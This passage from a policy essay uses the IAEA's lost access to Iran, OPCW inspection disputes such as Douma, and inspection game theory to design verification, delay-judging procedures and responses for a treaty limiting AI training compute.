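On 20 November the IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate fully and promptly, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran had already called the agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Araghchi argued that snapback had removed its basis. Inspectors still kept visiting undamaged sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records that they had by then visited all 13 except a power station in the early stages of construction. They had not visited any site that Israel or the United States had bombed.

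### Letters before the second war

The IAEA warned on 29 January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats.

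Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA could not tell what the vehicles were doing. On 18 February it offered to examine the new Isfahan enrichment plant's design at an office in Tehran if Iran did not want inspectors at the site. That would have given the IAEA some information, but drawings could not have confirmed what Iran had built.

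Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, the second time in nine months that an attack had come between two scheduled rounds of talks. The IAEA stopped all its inspections.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. They had no access anywhere else, so Iran had now closed the undamaged sites as well.

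| Period | What inspectors could check | What they could no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and, at short notice, other places | Nothing covered by the 2015 deal |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Declared nuclear sites and material | Centrifuge workshops and other places, apart from recordings held by Iran |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear sites and material | The same places, now without most of the extra cameras |
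| August 2025 to February 2026 | Undamaged sites, a few at a time | Bombed sites and the enriched uranium |
| June to December 2026 | Bushehr | Every other site |

### An accord that both sides read differently

In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that opened 60 days of talks and required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium. IAEA chief Grossi said that the memorandum explicitly placed the nuclear work under IAEA supervision, which would obviously require inspections (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). He thought it was "not essential" whether the inspections began in two days or ten.

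Iranian officials denied that any visits to the bombed sites were planned. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran wanted a final deal and an end to sanctions first. The words that Grossi quoted may allow both positions, because they set no date for the first visit. They cover nuclear activities "that are going to be carried out", so Iran could argue that supervision starts only when the dilution does. Grossi's reading is more practical, because inspectors need to know how much uranium there is before they can confirm that Iran has diluted all of it.

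For that visit, Grossi planned only for inspectors to check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The inspectors never got to make these checks. By mid-November, no negotiations on new limits to Iran's nuclear programme had begun, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition, and Trump had just said that he did not need a deal to end the war.

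### The referral and the November report

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) said that the IAEA's founding statute obliged the Board to make the report, and that they still hoped Iran would cooperate (the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

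Iran's foreign ministry blamed the attacks for any non-compliance, but they cannot have caused the non-compliance in the original finding, which the Board adopted the day before the bombing began. That finding concerned the uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The attacks are much more relevant to the later dispute over access.

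The referral had little practical effect, since Russia and China could veto any new measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access and called it Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

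In its next confidential report, on 13 November, the IAEA repeated that it could not rule out diversion. Inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in three months, whereas before June 2025 they had inspected sites in Iran almost daily, as Asharq Al-Awsat points out. The 440.9 kilograms was still the latest estimate, but nobody outside Iran had checked the stock for 17 months. The IAEA also could not locate 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

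The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three of Iran's four enrichment plants, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the fourth, at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network there, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*. An undamaged plant would matter a great deal, because Iran's 60 per cent uranium is enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

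Even if inspectors returned, they might be unable to account for all of Iran's 60 per cent uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of it is at one site. If inspectors found exactly 200 kilograms there, the missing 240.9 kilograms would contain up to 145 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly six significant quantities. Iran could say that the bombing had destroyed or buried it, and inspectors might have to dig through collapsed tunnels to check.

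### Stonewalling or self-protection

At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Their legal argument is that Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreement is in force, and the IAEA says Iran cannot suspend that agreement under any circumstances. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, argues that openness would be Iran's best protection against attack.

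Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The day before, his mission had argued that an attacker could use inspectors' information to choose targets. Iran also told the IAEA that it could not discuss restarting inspections while the American president publicly threatened its nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

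Iran reasonably fears that inspections would help an attacker choose targets. The locations of its older plants are already known, but a visit would show which equipment still works, which tunnels are open and where the surviving uranium is, all of which an attacker would want to know. Iran also has little reason to believe that openness protects it, since Israel attacked on the day Iran was due to show inspectors its new plant.

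This is an unusually severe form of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. The IAEA mainly wants to know how much uranium survives and where it is, and a truthful answer would also show an attacker where to strike. Managed access lets a state hide a control panel or a document, but not the location of the material that inspectors have come to measure.

However, security explains only part of Iran's conduct. Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021, more than four years before the bombing, and used access as a bargaining chip from then on. Its latest condition came on 29 November, when Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the strikes (JNS's *Iran*). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but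 he had not condemned Israel or the United States by name. Security does not explain this condition either, because a condemnation now would not protect the sites from another attack.

Iranian officials also give a practical reason for the delay, saying that bomb damage has blocked the way to underground sites (Mohammed (2026), in *Grossi*). That could excuse a late visit to a collapsed tunnel, but not the lack of a written report or the closure of research laboratories that the IAEA had confirmed were intact after the first war.

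In its November report, the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards a full return. The obvious early steps would be discussing design documents in Tehran and visiting the undamaged sites again, which would reveal little about the surviving uranium. Iran allowed such visits until February, so it could probably allow them again without much added risk. Checking the seals at Isfahan would be much harder to arrange. A full account of the uranium cannot be divided into harmless steps, because Iran would have to disclose where the material is.

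Diluting the uranium or sending it abroad, as Iran did under the 2015 deal, would remove this difficulty, because its location would no longer be worth hiding. But on 21 November 2026 Araghchi called giving up the uranium a "red line", and by early December inspectors had still not returned to any bombed site.

### What a gap would cost in a compute treaty

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in one month, the IAEA's detection goal for highly enriched uranium. That is 100 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and a tenth of a 10²⁷ FLOP limit. In a gap of 540 days, about as long as Iran's, the same chips could perform almost 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any training limit proposed so far.

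The damage would also be harder to repair. If inspectors find 400 kilograms of uranium where there used to be 440, they know that 40 kilograms is missing. But a developer can copy a trained model any number of times without changing the original, so an inspector who finds one copy, and even watches the host delete it, doesn't learn how many others exist.

| What inspectors need to re-establish | Can they do it after a gap? | What stays uncertain |
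|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | Yes, by measuring what the host shows them | Whether the host lost, used or hid any missing material |
| Number of centrifuges | Only at sites they can enter | Centrifuges made in unwatched workshops |
| Number of declared chips | Yes, by checking serial numbers | Chips acquired but never declared |
| Work that the chips did | Only if logs or snapshots survive | Anything the records do not cover |
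| Trained models | No | How many copies exist, and where |

Inspectors could recount the chips fairly easily after a gap in access, perhaps more easily than they could measure uranium in a bombed tunnel, but they would struggle to find out what the chips had been doing. Electricity records would help a little. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 100 MW, or 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the grid operator's meter showed only a tenth of that, the chips could not have been working at full power for the whole month. But a normal reading would be consistent with either serving customers or a forbidden training run.

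A gap in inspectors' access also leaves less time to respond with AI than with Iran's nuclear program. Iran would still have to enrich its uranium further and build a weapon, and it has lost most of the plants it would need, whereas an AI developer can start using a model as soon as training ends.

### Preserving evidence while governments negotiate

The 2021 camera arrangement sensibly aimed to keep a record that inspectors could use after a political settlement. A compute treaty could improve on it by never leaving the only copy with the host. Monitoring devices could encrypt the logs and send copies to both governments or to a neutral country, with the decryption key split so that neither side could read them alone. The host could still refuse to release its part of the key, but it couldn't erase the evidence. If the host objected to sending even encrypted logs abroad, it could keep them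 and send only hashes, as in Shavit's scheme.

A host that feared an attack might accept checks away from the site. Shavit suggests that operators could send randomly chosen servers to a neutral place, where inspectors could look for forbidden work without entering the data centre. This would hide the centre's layout and its condition after a strike, although the treaty's register would already have disclosed its location.

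Preserved logs do not stop a training run, so their value during talks depends on how much computation the agreement allows per run. If a host has 100,000 chips and runs above 10²⁷ FLOP are banned, negotiators could rely on sealed logs for a few weeks. With a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could finish a forbidden run within hours. The only adequate interim measure would then be a verified shutdown, with a meter that both sides could read from outside. The host would be more likely to accept this if its rival shut down an equal amount of computing power for as long as the talks lasted.

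The parties would have to install all of this equipment before a dispute, since a government that is refusing inspectors is unlikely to let them install new devices. They should also agree that the interim measures continue if the talks fail. In Iran, the first camera arrangement lasted three months, the Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks, and the talks under the 2026 memorandum were to last 60 days. Each time an arrangement ended, inspectors needed Iran's consent again.

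## Judging whether delay is a breach, and responding to it

When a visit is late, somebody has to decide whether the host has broken its duty to admit inspectors and how likely it is to be hiding a forbidden training run. Governments often confuse these two questions. Iraq's refusals to admit inspectors were real breaches, but by 2003 it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. A treaty can penalise a host for a late visit without requiring proof that it cheated, much as many countries penalise drivers who refuse a breath test without having to prove they were drunk.

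### A procedure for judging a delay

Whoever has to judge, whether a technical body or an official in a rival government, could work through the following steps.

1. Record when access fell due and get the host's reason in writing, so that the host cannot easily replace it with another one later.
2. Work out the last date on which a visit would still be useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 H100s and a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, this was day 15 of the gap.
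3. Ask the host for a substitute that respects its reason and preserves the evidence.
4. Compare the delay with the host's behaviour at other sites and on earlier visits.
5. Decide whether the host has broken the access rule, and estimate the chance of a hidden violation separately.

If the last useful date arrives with neither a visit nor an adequate substitute, the host should have to shut the chips down, even if its reason for the delay is genuine. A flood, for example, may excuse the host from a penalty, but inspectors still wouldn't know what the chips are doing.

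| Reason for the delay | What a host acting in good faith could offer | What suggests obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal scope | A sealed building while an arbitrator rules by a fixed date | The host objects only once inspectors reach the gate |
| Safety | A sealed site, live cameras and a date for reviewing the danger | The host's own staff keep working inside |
| Secrecy | Covered screens, or checks in a trusted cluster | The host rejects every form of managed access |
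| Inspectors' nationality | Inspectors from a neutral country | The host turns the neutral team away too |
| Logistics | Remote viewing until the team can travel | Visas and flights go wrong only before visits to certain sites |
| Linkage to talks | A fixed date for the visit, with copies of the logs abroad until then | The host adds a condition whenever the other side meets one |

Linkage is the weakest of these excuses, because unfinished talks don't prevent a visit. Iran used linkage when it demanded that the IAEA first condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. But if the treaty doesn't say whether access or relief comes first, a host that waits for relief may simply be bargaining.

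Logistical trouble is often innocent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, obliges its 193 members to make travel arrangements for inspectors in advance. By the end of May 2025, 51 of them had not named a point of entry, 20 had given no usable information about visas, and 107 had no radio frequencies on file for inspectors, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Most of these governments are presumably disorganised rather than hiding chemical weapons, so a missing visa proves little. A compute treaty could be written to take effect only after both sides had issued the visas and cleared the flights, which would make any later problem with them much more suspicious.

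Syria is a recent example of a long delay in good faith. Inspectors wanted to visit a military base that held undeclared items, some of which might have counted as chemical weapons. In 2025 the new Syrian government could not guarantee their safety, so the two sides agreed to postpone the visit, and the inspectors advised Syria to safeguard the items where they were. Syria supplied the security information on 4 January 2026, and the visit began on 27 January (OPCW, 2026). The danger was plausible, since the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* describes significant risks at several sites even though the government was cooperating. The two sides also had a plan to protect the evidence during the delay, and a similar plan for a data centre would have to include switching off the chips.

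### How much a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheats refuse more often than honest hosts. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of hosts are cheating, and that 80 per cent of cheats and 30 per cent of honest hosts refuse a certain kind of visit. Out of 1,000 hosts, 80 cheats and 270 honest hosts would refuse, so about 23 per cent of those refusing would be cheats.

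Now suppose that the treaty offers neutral inspectors, managed access and a choice of dates, and only 2 per cent of honest hosts still refuse. That is 18 hosts, so the chance rises to 80 in 98, or about 82 per cent. In general,

*chance of cheating after a refusal = pc / (pc + (1 − p)h)*

where *p* is the chance of cheating before the refusal, *c* the share of cheats that refuse, and *h* the share of honest hosts that refuse. Offering substitutes is therefore more than a courtesy to the host. Every honest reason that the treaty removes lowers *h* and makes the remaining refusals more informative.

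The result depends heavily on *p*, and governments are likely to disagree about its value. With *h* at 30 per cent, a rival that thought there was an even chance of cheating would raise its estimate to 73 per cent after the first refusal. A neutral government that started at 10 per cent would raise its estimate to only 23 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and more refusals of the same kind may not bring their estimates closer. If a host refuses five visits because it fears bombing, the last four refusals add very little evidence to the first. Iran's fear of attack raises *h* for visits to its uranium, but much less for visits to undamaged laboratories.

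Once a refusal makes a host look guilty, some cheats will also adapt by letting inspectors in and trying to hide the evidence. If only 20 per cent of cheats refuse, along with 2 per cent of honest hosts, a refusal raises the chance that a host is cheating to 53 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Inspectors still benefit, because they get into four-fifths of the cheats' sites instead of one-fifth.

### The basic inspection game

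Inspectors can deter violations even if they would probably miss any particular one. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US government commissioned studies of arms inspections, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey what they found about arms control, auditing and pollution. In the simplest game, a state that complies gains and loses nothing. A state that cheats gains *g* if nobody detects it and pays a penalty *F* if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *D*, cheating is worth on average

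*(1 − D)g − DF*

and the state has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which means

*D ≥ g/(g + F)*

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough. If delay halves that chance to 5 per cent, cheating becomes worth 5 on average, and the penalty has to rise to 190 to deter it again. (All the values here are illustrative.)

Inspectors also have to detect a violation soon enough for the agreement to achieve its purpose. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models the longest they can take as a "critical time". At the site with 1,000 H100s, this is 15 days from the start of a forbidden run. Suppose a visit always exposes the run and falls due on a random day in the first 30. Inspectors then have a 50 per cent chance of being in time, and a penalty of 10 deters a gain of 10. If the host can delay every visit by ten days, only visits due in the first five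 days are in time, so the chance drops to 17 per cent and the penalty needed rises to 50.

False alarms complicate the game because an honest state suffers from them too. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, includes this cost. If a false alarm costs the state *f* and happens with probability *α*, his condition becomes

*D ≥ (g + αf)/(g + F)*

because honesty no longer guarantees a loss of zero. With the earlier values, an *f* of 20 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the required chance of detection rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. At a rate of 50 per cent it doubles to 20.

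Avenhaus finds that full compliance is not stable if the inspector decides each time whether to verify. An inspector who expects the state to comply would rather skip the check and avoid false alarms, and once the state expects no check, it would rather cheat. Compliance becomes stable if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces beforehand how sensitive the test will be. A government that may overlook a late visit to protect trade talks, as Washington may have done with Megaspeed, has not committed itself to this.

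The model is weak for AI because nobody knows the gain, *g*. Daley accepts that a large enough lead in advanced AI might give a country a durable and decisive advantage. If that raised the gain to 1,000 while the penalty stayed at 90, inspectors would need a 92 per cent chance of detecting a violation. Governments are unlikely to be able to impose a penalty of that size on a great power, so a compute treaty would have to rely more on detecting violations early, or on stopping the chips, than on threats.

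### Douma, 2018: danger or obstruction?

On 7 April 2018, a gas attack on Douma, one of the last rebel-held towns in Syria, killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April in response. The full OPCW team reached Damascus on 15 April but did not enter Douma until 21 April.

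An OPCW (2018) update to member governments supports the view that the delay was about safety. Syria said on 16 April that the agreements for evacuating Douma barred its own army from entering, and that Russian military police controlled the sites. UN security staff visited two sites without the inspectors the next day. They withdrew from the first when a large crowd gathered, and at the second somebody shot at them and set off an explosive. An interim OPCW report, put online by the investigative group Bellingcat (2020), adds that Douma contained unexploded munitions and suspected sleeper cells.

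France and the United States accused Russia of blocking access, while Russia's foreign ministry said the inspectors had security guarantees from Syria and others, according to the German broadcaster DW. Western officials also suggested that Syria and Russia might be using the delay to tamper with the evidence. Both governments maintained that the incident was fabricated, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

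The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both could be true. The shooting was real, and the UN's own security staff thought the visit unsafe. But an ally of the suspected side controlled the streets and could enter the sites while inspectors could not. An honest government might easily have been unable to guarantee safety so soon after the fighting, so *h* was high and the delay alone proved little.

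It is more useful to ask what happened to the evidence during the delay. Syria did let inspectors interview some witnesses in Damascus, as the OPCW (2018) announced on 25 April. Russia could also have offered continuous video of both sites, or a cordon with UN observers at a safe distance. The OPCW's short public accounts mention no such arrangement, so the suspicion of tampering cannot be dismissed.

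Syria's later conduct looks worse. In 2021 it told the OPCW that an attack on one of its chemical weapons facilities had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that were evidence from Douma. It also refused a visa to one member of an inspection team, and the OPCW's head would not send the team without that member, according to The Rebel Yell's *Chemical weapons* (2021). These events cannot show why the inspectors were late in April 2018, but they would have justified a higher *p* the next time the government then in power cited safety.

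### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would give inspectors a much stronger right of entry than they had in Douma. Between 1997 and July 2025, when the OPCW last reported on the matter, no member had requested either a challenge inspection or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use.

Governments seem to have kept to milder methods since then. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain formally asked Russia for clarification, and Russia replied eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). In July the United States called for immediate and unrestricted inspections in Sudan, whose army it accuses of using chemical weapons; Sudan denies this (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). By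 24 November other members had asked Sudan for clarification too, but the OPCW's head said Sudan had still not sent enough detail (The Leader, *No Seat in The Hague*, 2026).

One obstacle is that a government has to make the accusation. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its head pointed out in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return. Greengarden called a challenge to Syria over Douma "uncharted territory". The longer the right to challenge goes unused, the more hostile its first use will look.

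Governments have also had less confrontational alternatives, such as the improvised missions the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. Some of these missions helped a country that was the victim, so the host had good reason to cooperate.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support, but it cannot be the full explanation, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection of a country without such backing either.

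A compute treaty could make challenge inspections routine by requiring each government to carry out a few every year. A visit would then no longer amount to an accusation, so an honest host would have less reason to refuse it.

### Automatic triggers

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, proposed triggering inspections automatically, so that no government would have to request one or act as accuser. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with any telemetry that operators volunteered. An anomaly in the computing data would trigger an inspection. The proposal leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

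This is the hardest part of the design, because violations are probably rare. Suppose the network checks 1,000 sites, one of which is doing forbidden training, using a test that detects a violation 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of honest sites. The test would raise about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. For about half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent. Electricity data are unlikely to be that reliable, since a new product, a repair or a heatwave can change how much power a data centre uses.

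A second check before any visit would help. After an alarm, the operator could have a few hours to release sealed logs or repeat a sample of its work in a trusted cluster. If this cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, inspectors would visit about four sites for every one with a real violation. This assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. The second check also takes time, and inspectors would have less than three days in total before a site with 10,000 chips could reach a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

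A state could also exploit the triggers. If it knew the limits, it could keep a secret run just below them, or stage harmless anomalies at many sites until inspectors were too busy to visit the important one. Voluntary telemetry would come mainly from operators with nothing to hide.

The proposal solves the problem of accusation, and honest governments would find visits easier to accept if a formula triggered them. But the host would still have to admit the inspectors after an alarm, and a great power that would shield an ally from a challenge could tell that ally to ignore the alarm.

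Triggers would work better if they responded to missing evidence rather than unusual evidence. A missed deadline for a visit, a broken seal or a failed data link needs much less interpretation than an odd pattern of electricity use. The 2022 US rule on delayed end-use checks works this way. Data links sometimes fail by accident, so the automatic consequence should be something an honest operator can tolerate for a few days, such as a spare link, a visit or a temporary shutdown.

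### Choosing a response

Before any dispute arises, Daley wants the parties to agree on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences it should have. His examples of graduated consequences are enhanced inspection and suspending reciprocal market access. The responses below differ in who has to act, and each can fail when the violator is powerful.

| Response | Who decides | How it can fail against a great power |
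|---|---|---|
| More inspection | The treaty's technical body | It refuses the extra visits too |
| Paused relief | The government that provides the relief | It makes the goods itself or buys them elsewhere |
| Reciprocal suspension | The other party | It accepts the loss, and the treaty collapses |
| Referral | The treaty's governing board, then the UN Security Council | It vetoes any action |
| Automatic penalties | The parties in advance, though somebody may still have to certify the breach | It ignores the penalty or blocks the certification |
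| Force | Individual governments, or the Security Council | It can retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons |

The strength of the response should depend on how likely cheating is and how much the response would hurt an honest host. If the chance of cheating is 23 per cent, cutting off all relief would punish an honest host about three times out of four. Extra inspections and a verified shutdown are easier to justify, because an honest host can end both by letting inspectors in. With 1,000 chips and a 15-day limit, the parties might agree on a shutdown after five days and a pause in relief after ten. With 10,000 chips, the shutdown would have to be immediate.

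Automatic penalties are meant to remove the temptation to ignore violations, but officials usually keep some control over when the penalties begin. American law required sanctions on Sudan only after the secretary of state determined, in April 2025, that its government had used chemical weapons. A second round followed in June 2026 because Sudan had not met the legal conditions for lifting the first, according to The National. The law made escalation hard to avoid, but five months later the OPCW was still waiting for details from Sudan.

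Treaty bodies can also impose penalties, though these are mild. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. Syria remained bound by all its obligations, including inspection, according to the human rights group SNHR. Keeping Syria in the treaty was sensible, since expelling a violator would free it from the rules. Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew its government in December 2024. Members have since restored its rights, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* from October 2026.

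Referral to the Security Council adds authority if the Council is united, but a veto can end the investigation itself. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW had concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin and chlorine. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW*. The OPCW then formed its own investigation team, where Russia had no veto. A compute treaty could copy this by letting its technical staff establish the facts without a political vote. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires such a vote for challenge inspections.

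Responding is even harder when the accused state is a great power. Britain says that Russia has used nerve agents for assassination and is using riot-control chemicals as a weapon in Ukraine. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain asked other members to support an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Even if the investigation reached a firm finding, members could respond only with sanctions and diplomatic pressure. Nobody proposes bombing Russian chemical plants, although three Western governments bombed Syrian ones within a week of the Douma attack.

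In a treaty between the United States and China, neither could count on an outside authority to enforce the rules, so each would depend on what it could withhold from the other. Responding to a delay by suspending inspections would be a poor choice, because each government would lose its view of the other's data centres, as happened with New START. Lifting the compute limit would be worse, since it would permit the training run the treaty was meant to prevent. Suspending cloud access or the next batch of chips would be better, because the provider could restore the supply once inspectors were let in.
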